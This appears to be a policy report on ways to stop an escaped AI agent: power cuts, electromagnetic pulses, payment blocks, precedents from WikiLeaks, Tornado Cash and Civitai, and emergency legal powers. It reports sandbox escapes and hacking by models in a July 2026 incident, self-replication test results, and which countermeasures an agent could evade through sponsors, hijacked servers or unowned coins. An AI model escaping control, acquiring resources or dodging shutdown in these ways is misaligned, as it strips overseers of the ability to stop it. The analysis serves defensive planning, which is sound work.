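Hospitals in Spain and Portugal switched to generators and postponed routine treatment, and data centres also had backup power. Transport was much more vulnerable. Trains stopped between stations across Spain, and rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers.

Households vary far more in how well they can cope. A common size of home battery stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 60-watt laptop for nine days or a 450-watt gaming desktop for 30 hours if it powers nothing else. A small 2-kilowatt petrol generator could run four such desktops for as long as the owner had fuel, but it would have to be outdoors, where neighbours would hear it.

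Most rooftop solar systems shut down when the grid fails, so that they don't send electricity into lines that people are repairing. A system can keep supplying the house only if the owner has installed equipment that disconnects the house from the grid, usually along with a battery. A portable panel that charges a laptop directly still works in a blackout.

A regional cut would work best against an agent that had spread across ordinary desktop computers without their owners' knowledge. Nearly all of those machines would stop at once, and so would the home routers they used to communicate. The owners would have no reason to use scarce generator fuel to keep the agent running. But the agent might start again when the computers did, and copies outside the region would keep running throughout.

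A power cut would be least effective against people who expected it and had prepared. A day without power would stop few of them, so the outage would have to last until their batteries and fuel ran out. By then, people who depend on medical equipment, refrigerated medicine or electric heating would have been in danger for days. Many of them couldn't afford a home battery, let alone the cost of leaving the area.

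### Electromagnetic pulse

A more extreme idea is to destroy the electronics instead of cutting their power. A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in equipment on the ground. Vermeer examined this as a last resort in the same paper that discusses the global internet shutdown.

Vermeer doubts that it would work. Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do to real electronics, and setting one off may be the only way to find out. Buildings weaken the pulse, and those that house large computing facilities may weaken it more than most. Equipment attached to long wires is more vulnerable, so the pulse could cripple the power grid but leave many unplugged laptops intact.

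Vermeer estimates that it would also take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at high field strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers would have no reliable way to tell this from the start of a nuclear war, and might respond with their own weapons. Even if they did not, people would have destroyed much of the infrastructure they needed to deal with any surviving copies of the AI. Vermeer concludes that if responders can identify specific targets, other options would probably be better, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region.

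## How AI agents pay, and who can block the payment

Blocking a payment can be far more precise than cutting power to a region, because a bank or payment company can refuse a single customer. But it affects only AI systems that have to buy something.

### What decentralized AI has to buy

A person who already has a model on a laptop pays only for electricity. A laptop that draws 60 watts around the clock uses about 25 cents of electricity a day, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A payment block could stop the owner from buying a better graphics card, but not from using the laptop.

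An agent on rented servers has to pay for them, and often for inference, data, tools and hired people. Its costs depend heavily on the size of the model. The cheap model that Qu and colleagues cite costs about $24 a day to run. A server with eight high-end chips, enough for a trillion-parameter model, would cost about $380 a day at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

### Three ways to pay

An agent can pay with a card or bank account, through an account with the company that provides the service, or with stablecoins.

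Banks have to verify their customers' identity, so an agent normally uses a card that belongs to a person or company. When the agent buys something, the seller's payment processor, such as Stripe, checks for signs of fraud and sends the request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. An agent that sells its work for card payments also needs a processor, which can hold back its earnings.

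A hosting or model company usually asks new customers for a payment card and a phone number, and sometimes for identity documents. The customer pays in advance or gets a monthly bill. The company issues a key that the agent sends with its requests, much like a password.

Stablecoins are entries on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. A person usually buys them from an exchange, which checks the person's identity, and moves them to a wallet whose key the agent holds. The agent can then spend them through x402, a protocol that builds payment into a web request. In the sequence that *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes, the agent requests something, such as a search result, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorization and sends the request again, without any person reviewing the purchase. A company called a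 facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

| Step | Who can stop it | What they go by | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card: opening the account | Bank | Identity documents | Before the first payment |
| Card: paying | Bank, card network or processor | Amount, seller, usual spending | Seconds |
| Card: after paying | Cardholder, through the bank | The cardholder's complaint | Weeks |
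| Provider account: signing up | Hosting or model company | Card, phone number, sometimes identity documents | Minutes to days |
| Provider account: using it | The same company | Unpaid bills, complaints, suspicious use | Minutes, once it decides |
| Stablecoin: buying coins | Exchange | Identity documents, sanctions lists | Before the coins reach the wallet |
| Stablecoin: paying | Seller or facilitator | Wallet address and signature | Seconds |
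| Stablecoin: holding coins | Issuer | Court orders, police or government requests | At once, after internal approval |

Card networks and processors can also refuse to serve a whole website, as they did with WikiLeaks and Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. A facilitator has less power because a seller can switch to another one or accept transfers directly.

Of all these companies, the model company knows most about what an agent is doing, because it can read the agent's requests. A hosting company usually sees only billing details, traffic and complaints from other people. Either can stop the agent faster than a bank can. If a bank cancels the card but the hosting company does nothing, the agent keeps running for roughly

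days left ≈ days already paid for + money it can still spend ÷ daily cost.

An agent with a week of prepaid server time and $300 in a wallet would last almost 20 days at $24 a day. Freezing the wallet would cut that to a week.

### Payment schemes built for agents

Technology, card and cryptocurrency companies have developed several ways for AI agents to make purchases. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorized what the agent buys. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from a merchant in a conversation with an AI assistant. Stripe and the company Tempo built MPP, with contributions from Visa, so that software can pay for services such as inference. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and the foundation that now runs it has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

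AP2 connects a purchase to a user's permission, whereas x402 has no identity check of its own. Owners can list their agents in public registries, but Hodge notes that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

AI agents make many tiny payments. Grigera Naón reports that x402 had handled more than 138 million payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents, and a card fee can exceed that. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments on three blockchains, worth a total of $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of only $15.0 million for x402, and about $25,000 for MPP in its first few weeks.

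Much of this money doesn't come from agents. An ordinary script can make the same payments and leave the same record. Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test then counted any payer that made small payments of varying size, and 7.5% of the remaining value passed. Only 0.6% passed a strict test, which also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either be in a registry or have used more than one seller. The true share may be higher, because an agent that always buys the same service at the same price looks like a script.

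Hodge estimates that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. One eight-chip server costs about $11,500 a month at $2 per chip-hour, so all of these agents together could not afford one. Most agents also seem to depend on people for money. About 90% of the active wallets in Grigera Naón's report received another deposit within 30 days, apparently because developers were topping them up for continuing work.

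### How issuers freeze stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer controls the program that records who owns the coins. The issuer can freeze a wallet by adding the wallet's address to a blacklist, and the program then rejects transfers from that address. The owner still has the key but can't spend the coins. *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) warns businesses that they face this risk even if they keep nothing on an exchange.

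Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. Circle, which issues USDC, froze $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period. Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* reports that Circle acted mainly on court or regulatory orders. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses after the US government shared information with it (FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026)). EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* states that Tether has released only 3.6% of the addresses it has blacklisted, and that it destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

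Circle matters more for agents, because 99.6% of the money Hodge traced through x402 was in USDC. Circle's past freezes averaged about $290,000 per address, while an agent that pays for servers week by week might hold a few hundred dollars. A wallet that small would probably go unnoticed unless investigators were already looking for that agent.

Freezes would also have to be quick. Several people must approve each Tether freeze, and AMLBot describes the delay between a request and the freeze as a "window of opportunity" for criminals. Agents now spend money soon after they get it. By Grigera Naón's figures, a typical new wallet in the third quarter of 2026 made a payment within 18 minutes of receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025. A freeze that takes a day may therefore come after much of the money is gone, though it would still make the wallet useless for later deposits.

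An agent could avoid issuers by holding a cryptocurrency that has none, such as Bitcoin. It would need sellers that accept Bitcoin, or a way to exchange it, and its budget would rise and fall with Bitcoin's price.

### What US law requires of issuers

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows approved issuers to issue stablecoins only if they have the technology to obey any lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy the coins or prevent their transfer, and will obey it. The order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. Exchanges and similar companies may not offer a foreign issuer's coins in the United States unless that issuer can and will obey such orders too.

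The GENIUS Act and the final rule from the OCC, one of the main bank regulators, take effect on 18 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). For now, Tether and Circle freeze coins under their own terms of service and other laws.

Stablecoins can be frozen even when they are held in a private wallet. The GENIUS Act exempts transactions through such wallets from its limits on who may issue and sell stablecoins, but not from freezing. Issuers must be able to freeze coins even when the holder has no relationship with the issuer (Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*). A rule the US Treasury proposed in April 2026 would require issuers to block illegal transfers between other people as well as those they are party to themselves (Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*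 (2026)).

A freeze order has to identify the coins or accounts, so it probably couldn't cover the money of all AI agents. Somebody would have to list the agents' addresses, but the blockchain doesn't show which addresses belong to agents, and the issuers don't know either. FinCEN and OFAC's April proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), notes that many issuers deal directly with only a few larger companies, often exchanges, which pass the coins on to everyone else. Regulators don't plan to close this gap. In June they proposed that issuers check the identity of their direct customers only, and called a "global" requirement unfeasible, according to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026).

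### Tests of agents' ability to get money and servers

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether agents could do the tasks they would need to survive on their own. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 types of task, many of them set in simulated versions of cloud companies and payment services. Of the seven leading models tested, the best had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed that threshold for 9 types.

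The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed the identity check, and AISI concluded that they would struggle to use ordinary financial services without "human enablers". AISI expected newer models to do much better on the check.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves on new servers and keeping access to them.

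These results may understate how hard it is for agents to earn money, because the tasks were simplified and real customers are harder to win over than simulated ones. In Bottleneck Labs' 2026 trial, seven newer models with real accounts and real money earned nothing in three days. Identity checks may be a weaker barrier now than in AISI's tests, which are more than a year old, though Bengio and colleagues still considered them an obstacle in February 2026. Lack of income therefore seems to limit agents more at present than the risk that someone will freeze their wallets.

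### Which AI systems a payment block would stop

A payment block works best against an agent that has to buy its own servers and has no one to help it. The exchange, the stablecoin issuer and the hosting company can each cut it off, and it has little income to replace what it loses. Spreading the money over many wallets would help it only a little. Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in a recent 12-month period, so an issuer could block a thousand copies of the agent that each had their own wallet. Finding the wallets is harder, but because the blockchain is public, investigators who know one wallet can follow its payments to others it funded.

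Blocking an AI agent's payments is much less effective if a human is willing to sponsor the agent. If an issuer freezes the agent's wallet, the sponsor can fund a new one or pay for the server with a card. Authorities would then have to stop the sponsor, who is easier to identify than the agent because banks and exchanges have the sponsor's name. Knowing who the sponsor is helps little if they live in a country that won't cooperate.

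Stolen resources also make payment blocks less effective. A stolen card works only until its owner or the bank notices, but an agent on a hijacked server doesn't need to pay, because the server's owner is already paying the bills. In tests, agents have broken into other machines and copied themselves onto them, so a payment block might push a capable rogue agent towards theft.

A payment block does not stop someone running a model at home, or peer-to-peer inference on computers that volunteers contribute for free. If the network pays its contributors, a block could drive some of them away, but those who want to keep the model running could stay.

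## What past financial cutoffs achieved

Payment companies have rarely had reason to act against AI agents, but they have cut off many organisations and websites. When banks, card networks or payment firms refuse to serve someone, critics call it financial deplatforming. WikiLeaks, which relied on donations, lost most of its income this way in 2010. The US government tried a similar cutoff in 2022 against Tornado Cash, a program that runs without an owner. Civitai, a company that distributes AI image models, lost card processing in 2025.

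### WikiLeaks, from December 2010

WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 leaked US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. WikiLeaks (2011) said a financial blockade against it began on 7 December and blamed Bank of America, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Western Union. No court had ordered the companies to act, and Associated Press (2011) reported that each gave its own explanation. WikiLeaks suspected political pressure, but Senator Joe Lieberman's office told The New American that neither he nor his staff had contacted Mastercard or Visa.

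Average monthly donations to WikiLeaks fell from more than €100,000 in 2010 to €6,000–7,000 in 2011. This drop of about 94% is close to the 95% of revenue that WikiLeaks said it had lost. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, since 2010 was the year of its most famous releases. WikiLeaks' estimate of its total loss, given as up to €50 million in Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight 'financial blockade' as funds dwindle*, is much harder to believe. At the 2010 rate, it would have lost about €1 million by late October 2011. A loss of €50 million would require donations to have otherwise grown almost fiftyfold.

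WikiLeaks kept publishing for most of 2011, and in September it released the whole set of cables without redactions. In October it suspended publication to concentrate on raising money. Its founder, Julian Assange, said it needed $3.5 million for the next year, or about $290,000 a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business*. Donations at the 2011 level would have covered 3% of that, and donations at the 2010 average would have covered half.

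WikiLeaks suspended publishing for about five weeks. In December 2011 it began releasing documents about surveillance companies, and in February 2012 it began releasing emails from the private intelligence firm Stratfor. The diplomatic cables would have stayed public even if WikiLeaks had gone bankrupt, because supporters had copied the site to more than a thousand other servers in the first weeks of the blockade.

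WikiLeaks also complained to the European Commission's competition department and prepared lawsuits in several countries. It won in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ruled in April 2013 that Visa's local partner had unlawfully ended a contract to process its donations. By then donors could give in Bitcoin, which WikiLeaks had accepted since June 2011, or by card through an American charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had collected donations for it since December 2012. Criminal law did more lasting damage than the blockade. Assange spent years in hiding and then in prison before pleading guilty in June 2024 to a conspiracy charge over the leaks. Much of the archive was still online when he returned to Australia.

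### Tornado Cash, from August 2022

Anyone can see every payment on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, hides the link between sender and recipient. A user deposits a standard amount of cryptocurrency into a pool with other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later, the user withdraws the same amount to a new wallet, using the code to prove that one of the deposits is theirs without revealing which. If the pool holds 1,000 equal deposits, an observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the right one.

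The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that carry out transactions by fixed rules. Since the developers gave up their power to change the pools in 2020, nobody has been able to edit them or switch them off. The pools also have no running costs, because users pay the network fee for each transaction.

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office barred Americans from using Tornado Cash. Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* reports the allegation that Tornado Cash had laundered $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. According to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash sanction cooperation was “mixed,” NY Fed finds*, the US government had never before sanctioned a smart contract that leaves users in control of their own money. Within days, Circle froze the USDC in the sanctioned pools, GitHub took down the code, and the project's website went offline.

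Because the blockchain is public, researchers could measure the effects of the sanctions. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting effect, with falls in the number and value of transactions and a less diverse set of users. The program also conceals withdrawals less well when fewer people use it, because each withdrawal has fewer deposits to hide among.

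Yet *Regulating Decentralized Systems* also reports that net flows into most of the pools returned to or exceeded their earlier level. Net flow is deposits minus withdrawals, so it can recover while use stays low. A pool with 100 deposits and 90 withdrawals a week has the same net flow as one with 20 deposits and 10 withdrawals. The recovery therefore shows that people were still willing to leave money in the pools, but use may have stayed below normal.

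The sanctions might have gone further if the computers that run Ethereum had enforced them. A transaction takes effect only when a computer called a block proposer adds it to the blockchain, and a proposer can leave out any transaction it likes. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) examines how far proposers cooperated with the sanctions, and the evidence was mixed. Partial cooperation achieves little. Ethereum has room for a new block every 12 seconds, so if a share r of proposers refuse a transaction,

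average wait ≈ 12 seconds ÷ (1 − r).

If the operators who assemble 90% of Ethereum's blocks refused a transaction, it would take about two minutes to go through, and at 99%, about 20 minutes. Only near-universal refusal would stop it. Still, Ledger Insights reports that the New York Fed researchers considered Ethereum's resistance to censorship "tenuous". A few companies assemble most of the blocks, so near-universal refusal is less far-fetched than it would be among thousands of independent operators.

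Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court held that a smart contract nobody can own, control or change is not property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. Its pools kept working throughout the 31 months of sanctions and are still on Ethereum.

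Prosecutors had more success against the program's developers, but convicting them did not affect the pools. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

Tornado Cash is the closest precedent for an AI agent that runs without an owner, but the agent would be easier to stop. A hosting company can shut down an agent on its servers, whereas no single company can remove Tornado Cash's pools from the thousands of computers that run Ethereum. A model running on a home computer needs no paid hosting, so it resembles Tornado Cash more closely.

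### Civitai, from 2025

Most of the models on Civitai are small add-ons that let an open-weight model reproduce a particular character, style or person. Downloads are mostly free, and the company earns money mainly by running the models for customers, who pay in a site currency called Buzz. Civitai's figures for 2024 add up to about $2.1 million in revenue, 80% of it from generating images and video, against $5.3 million in costs.

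| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Payment processors tell Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose their services |
| 23 April 2025 | Civitai bans some extreme content and makes content about real people harder to find |
| 22 May 2025 | The card processor leaves, and Civitai announces that it will remove all models and images of real people |
| September 2025 | 13,800 people buy Buzz, down from 29,500 in April |
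| October 2025 | Card payments return, on a separate site without sexual content |
| April 2026 | Sexual content moves to its own site, which accepts only cryptocurrency |
| November 2026 | Both sites are running |

The January ultimatum and the sales figures come from Civitai (2025), which had an interest in portraying the processors as unreasonable. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* confirmed that Civitai was losing its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reported that the April bans covered depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. Civitai also stopped people from earning money with content about real people.

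Civitai lost card payments despite these concessions. According to its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the concessions were needed just to begin talks with specialist processors, and reversing them would have ended those talks. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes removing depictions of real people as a further condition. The rule covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe as a reason for the rule, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

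The number of Buzz buyers fell by 53% between April and September. How long a company can survive such a loss depends on

months left = savings ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income).

Based on its 2024 figures, Civitai was losing about $265,000 a month before the cutoff. If revenue fell in line with the number of buyers, the monthly loss would have grown to about $358,000, and the same savings would have lasted about 25% less time. Civitai could absorb this because customer revenue had never covered most of its costs. The company is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

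The date of the 2026 split comes from a competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). Civitai was still adding features to its sites every week in November, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). So the company survived, and it still serves the content that the processors first told it to remove, though without card payments.

### Where the deleted models went

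Users started saving copies of models as soon as the rules changed. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tracked 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for purposes that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict. The day after Civitai's April announcement, a large batch of its models appeared in an outside archive. About 12% of the models in the study remained available elsewhere after the original site banned them. The paper traced 3,820 archived files to just 424 accounts.

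Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the May ban. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on another site, where users had reposted them under meaningless names. The number of surviving copies must be higher, because a reporter can't count the ones on people's own disks. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) also point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that the ban didn't affect models people had already downloaded.

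All 50,000 deleted models would fit on two large hard disks if they averaged about 670 MB, the size of the average Civitai download in 2024. Most were probably smaller.

The deletions still made abuse less convenient. Before the ban, someone could search Civitai for a celebrity's name and generate images on the company's servers. Afterwards, they had to find an archived copy of the model and run it on their own computer or another service. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography significantly, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted sexual content and celebrity models under the same pressure, which made alternatives scarcer.

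The evidence of an effect on what people made is weaker. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new models on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May, among the kinds they studied. That count includes many kinds of content that the new rules didn't cover, so it can't show whether people made fewer models of real people.

### Why organisations gave way and copies did not

Payment pressure gave Civitai a reason to change its rules because the company wanted to keep selling to ordinary customers who pay by card. The people who archived the models had no comparable reason to comply, since they weren't selling anything. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position to Civitai if they also sell access to hosted models or depend on investors. Banks and card networks could probably push such a developer to release its next model with more safeguards or to withhold the weights, but copies of its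 earlier models would keep running.

Whether an organisation gives in to a financial cutoff depends on more than how much income it loses. WikiLeaks lost a much larger share of its income than Civitai did, yet it didn't change what it was willing to publish. Its staff and donors cared more about the cause than about money, and the same may be true of some people who distribute AI models.

Both organisations also tried to rely less on the payment companies. WikiLeaks turned to Bitcoin, and Civitai experimented with gift cards and cryptocurrency. Civitai then announced plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no payment processor or government could shut it down. If the plan succeeds, there will be no central company left to pressure. Using the payment chokepoint often may therefore make it less effective.

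A rogue AI agent wouldn't change its conduct to keep a bank's approval, so a payment block could work only by making it run out of money. An agent with no sponsor is more vulnerable to this than any of the three earlier targets, because it has only the server time it has already paid for. WikiLeaks had reserves and loyal supporters, which let it last ten months on about 6% of its usual donations, and Civitai had investors.

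### Arguments for and against financial deplatforming

The main complaint about these cutoffs is that payment companies can ruin an organisation that no court has found guilty of anything. In a statement quoted by The World (2016), WikiLeaks called its blockade "outside of any accountable, public process" and said the US government had found no lawful grounds for a financial blockade. Tornado Cash's users had a government decision to challenge, but a site that loses its card processor usually has only a contract, which may let the processor end the service at any time.

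Much of the harm from financial cutoffs falls on lawful users. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe's rules push sex workers towards services that take a far larger share of their earnings. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked federal regulators to investigate Mastercard over similar treatment. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* objects to the pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, but accepts that people used some of the Civitai models to cause harm. The Civitai ban also removed models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire.

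Processors have little reason to be more careful. At a 3% fee, a processor would earn about $63,000 a year from a site with Civitai's 2024 revenue. Checking thousands of models or defending one lawsuit could easily cost more, so dropping the customer is cheaper.

The case for financial cutoffs is that they are quick, reversible and much less harmful than cutting power or networks. Civitai had about 30,000 paying customers in the month before it lost card payments, whereas the Texas power cuts of 2021 hit more than 4.5 million homes and businesses. Iran's January 2026 internet blackout cost about $35 million a day by the government's estimate. One day of it cost about 25 times what WikiLeaks lost in the first ten months of its payment blockade, estimated from its 2010 donations. A financial cutoff does not shut off breathing equipment, as a power cut can, but a frozen account can still leave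 someone unable to pay for food or rent.

The claim that financial cutoffs are reversible is the weakest part of this argument. Civitai regained card payments for part of its business within five months, but only by meeting the processors' demands. Those who went to court waited far longer. The Icelandic ruling came more than two years after the blockade of WikiLeaks began, and the Tornado Cash ruling came 27 months after the sanctions. A payment company can restore service in minutes, but the recipient still loses the donations people would have made during the cutoff.

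A short freeze that expired unless a court extended it would keep most of the speed and limit the damage from mistakes. Even a two-week freeze might be enough for a rogue agent that pays its rent weekly, though officials would still have to identify the right wallet first.

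## Legal powers to order a cutoff

A payment company can drop a customer under the terms of its contract, but a government needs legal authority to close a network or freeze an account. In the United States, officials facing a rogue AI would mostly have to use laws written for war, foreign sanctions and ordinary crime.

### Wartime powers over US networks

The president's broadest power over communications comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The president may close radio stations or hand them to a government department after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress added a power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but made it harder to invoke. The president may close any facility for wire communication, or put the government in charge of it, only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United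 States".

Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. The wording probably covers internet providers too, though no court has settled the question. In an AI emergency, a president could close mobile networks and satellite terminals by declaring a national emergency, but would have to declare a threat of war to close the fibre lines that serve data centres, where an autonomous agent is more likely to run. A threat-of-war declaration would be easier to defend if a foreign government had released the agent.

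Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 during the Second World War to put radio and wire communications under a government board. No president has used it to shut down the internet. In 2010, Senator Joe Lieberman and others proposed a narrower emergency power over critical networks. Critics called the proposal an "internet kill switch", and the sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president more power than their bill would. After Egypt's shutdown in January 2011, they added a clause denying the president any authority to shut down the internet. Congress never passed the bill, so section 706 remains unchanged.

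### Emergency powers over US payments

The main law for cutting off payments is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress wrote it to limit presidents' peacetime use of a First World War trading law. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then block payments and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Jimmy Carter first used it in 1979 to freeze Iranian government assets, and presidents have since used it for dozens of sanctions programmes. One of them, created in 2015 against foreign hackers, was the basis for the sanctions on Tornado Cash.

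That is the closest it has come to an AI agent, and the foreign requirement would often be an obstacle. If an American company's agent escaped and began spending money, the threat would have started in the United States. Officials would also have to show that a foreigner had an interest in the agent's wallet, which would be hard if the agent had no owner. The court ruling in favor of Tornado Cash's users probably wouldn't protect the wallet, because stablecoins are ordinary property, unlike a program that nobody can own.

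For a domestic agent, a court order would be more suitable. Besides freezing accounts, courts can authorise action on particular computers. Since 2016, a single federal judge has been able to authorise, with a warrant, remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' software from hundreds of American machines before telling their owners. The same approach might remove copies that a rogue agent had planted on hijacked computers. It would not work against an open-weight model that someone runs lawfully at home, because there would be no crime to investigate.

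### Existing powers in Britain and the European Union

British ministers can order a network closed in peacetime. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make much wider emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them. Ministers did not use that act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

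The Treasury can also freeze the money of governments or residents of other countries who threaten Britain's economy or people's lives. Parliament granted this power in a law on terrorism and crime passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2008 the Treasury used it against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

The European Union has a power written for AI that applies to the sale of models. According to the blogger Goryachev, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Withdrawal would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

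### The July 2026 incident

The proposals of 2026 followed an accident at OpenAI. In July the company was testing how well several of its models, including the unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into computers. The models worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that let them download software tools but was supposed to keep them off the rest of the internet. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes how they broke out, took tens of thousands of actions, and got into Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answers. Several agents had been messaging one another about weaknesses and successful attacks.

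According to *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, AI models found a previously unknown security flaw and were loose on the internet for four days. They also used exposed logins to enter at least four other services. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had entered outside companies' systems. In those cases, a contractor had given the models internet access by mistake, so they hadn't broken out.

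### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would bind any company that runs an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

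These companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, so for a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance would cost as much as the system earns in a year.

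The bill would do little about open-weight models. A large company that hosts someone else's open model could meet the conditions, and the department could then order it to stop. But the bill probably would not cover an agent that runs its own copy of the weights on a rented server, because the hosting company supplies a computer and not an AI system. Nor would it cover a person with a laptop. Many open models may also be too cheap to qualify. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies.

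The bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped. The requirement that a system be offered to others is harder to get around, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol.

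In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### California's order and recommendations

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order bound state agencies, not AI companies. It called for experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

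Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, released on 18 November, that would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use this power when a company refused to act, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026). The recommendations were not yet law in early December. Legislators could start filing bills on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

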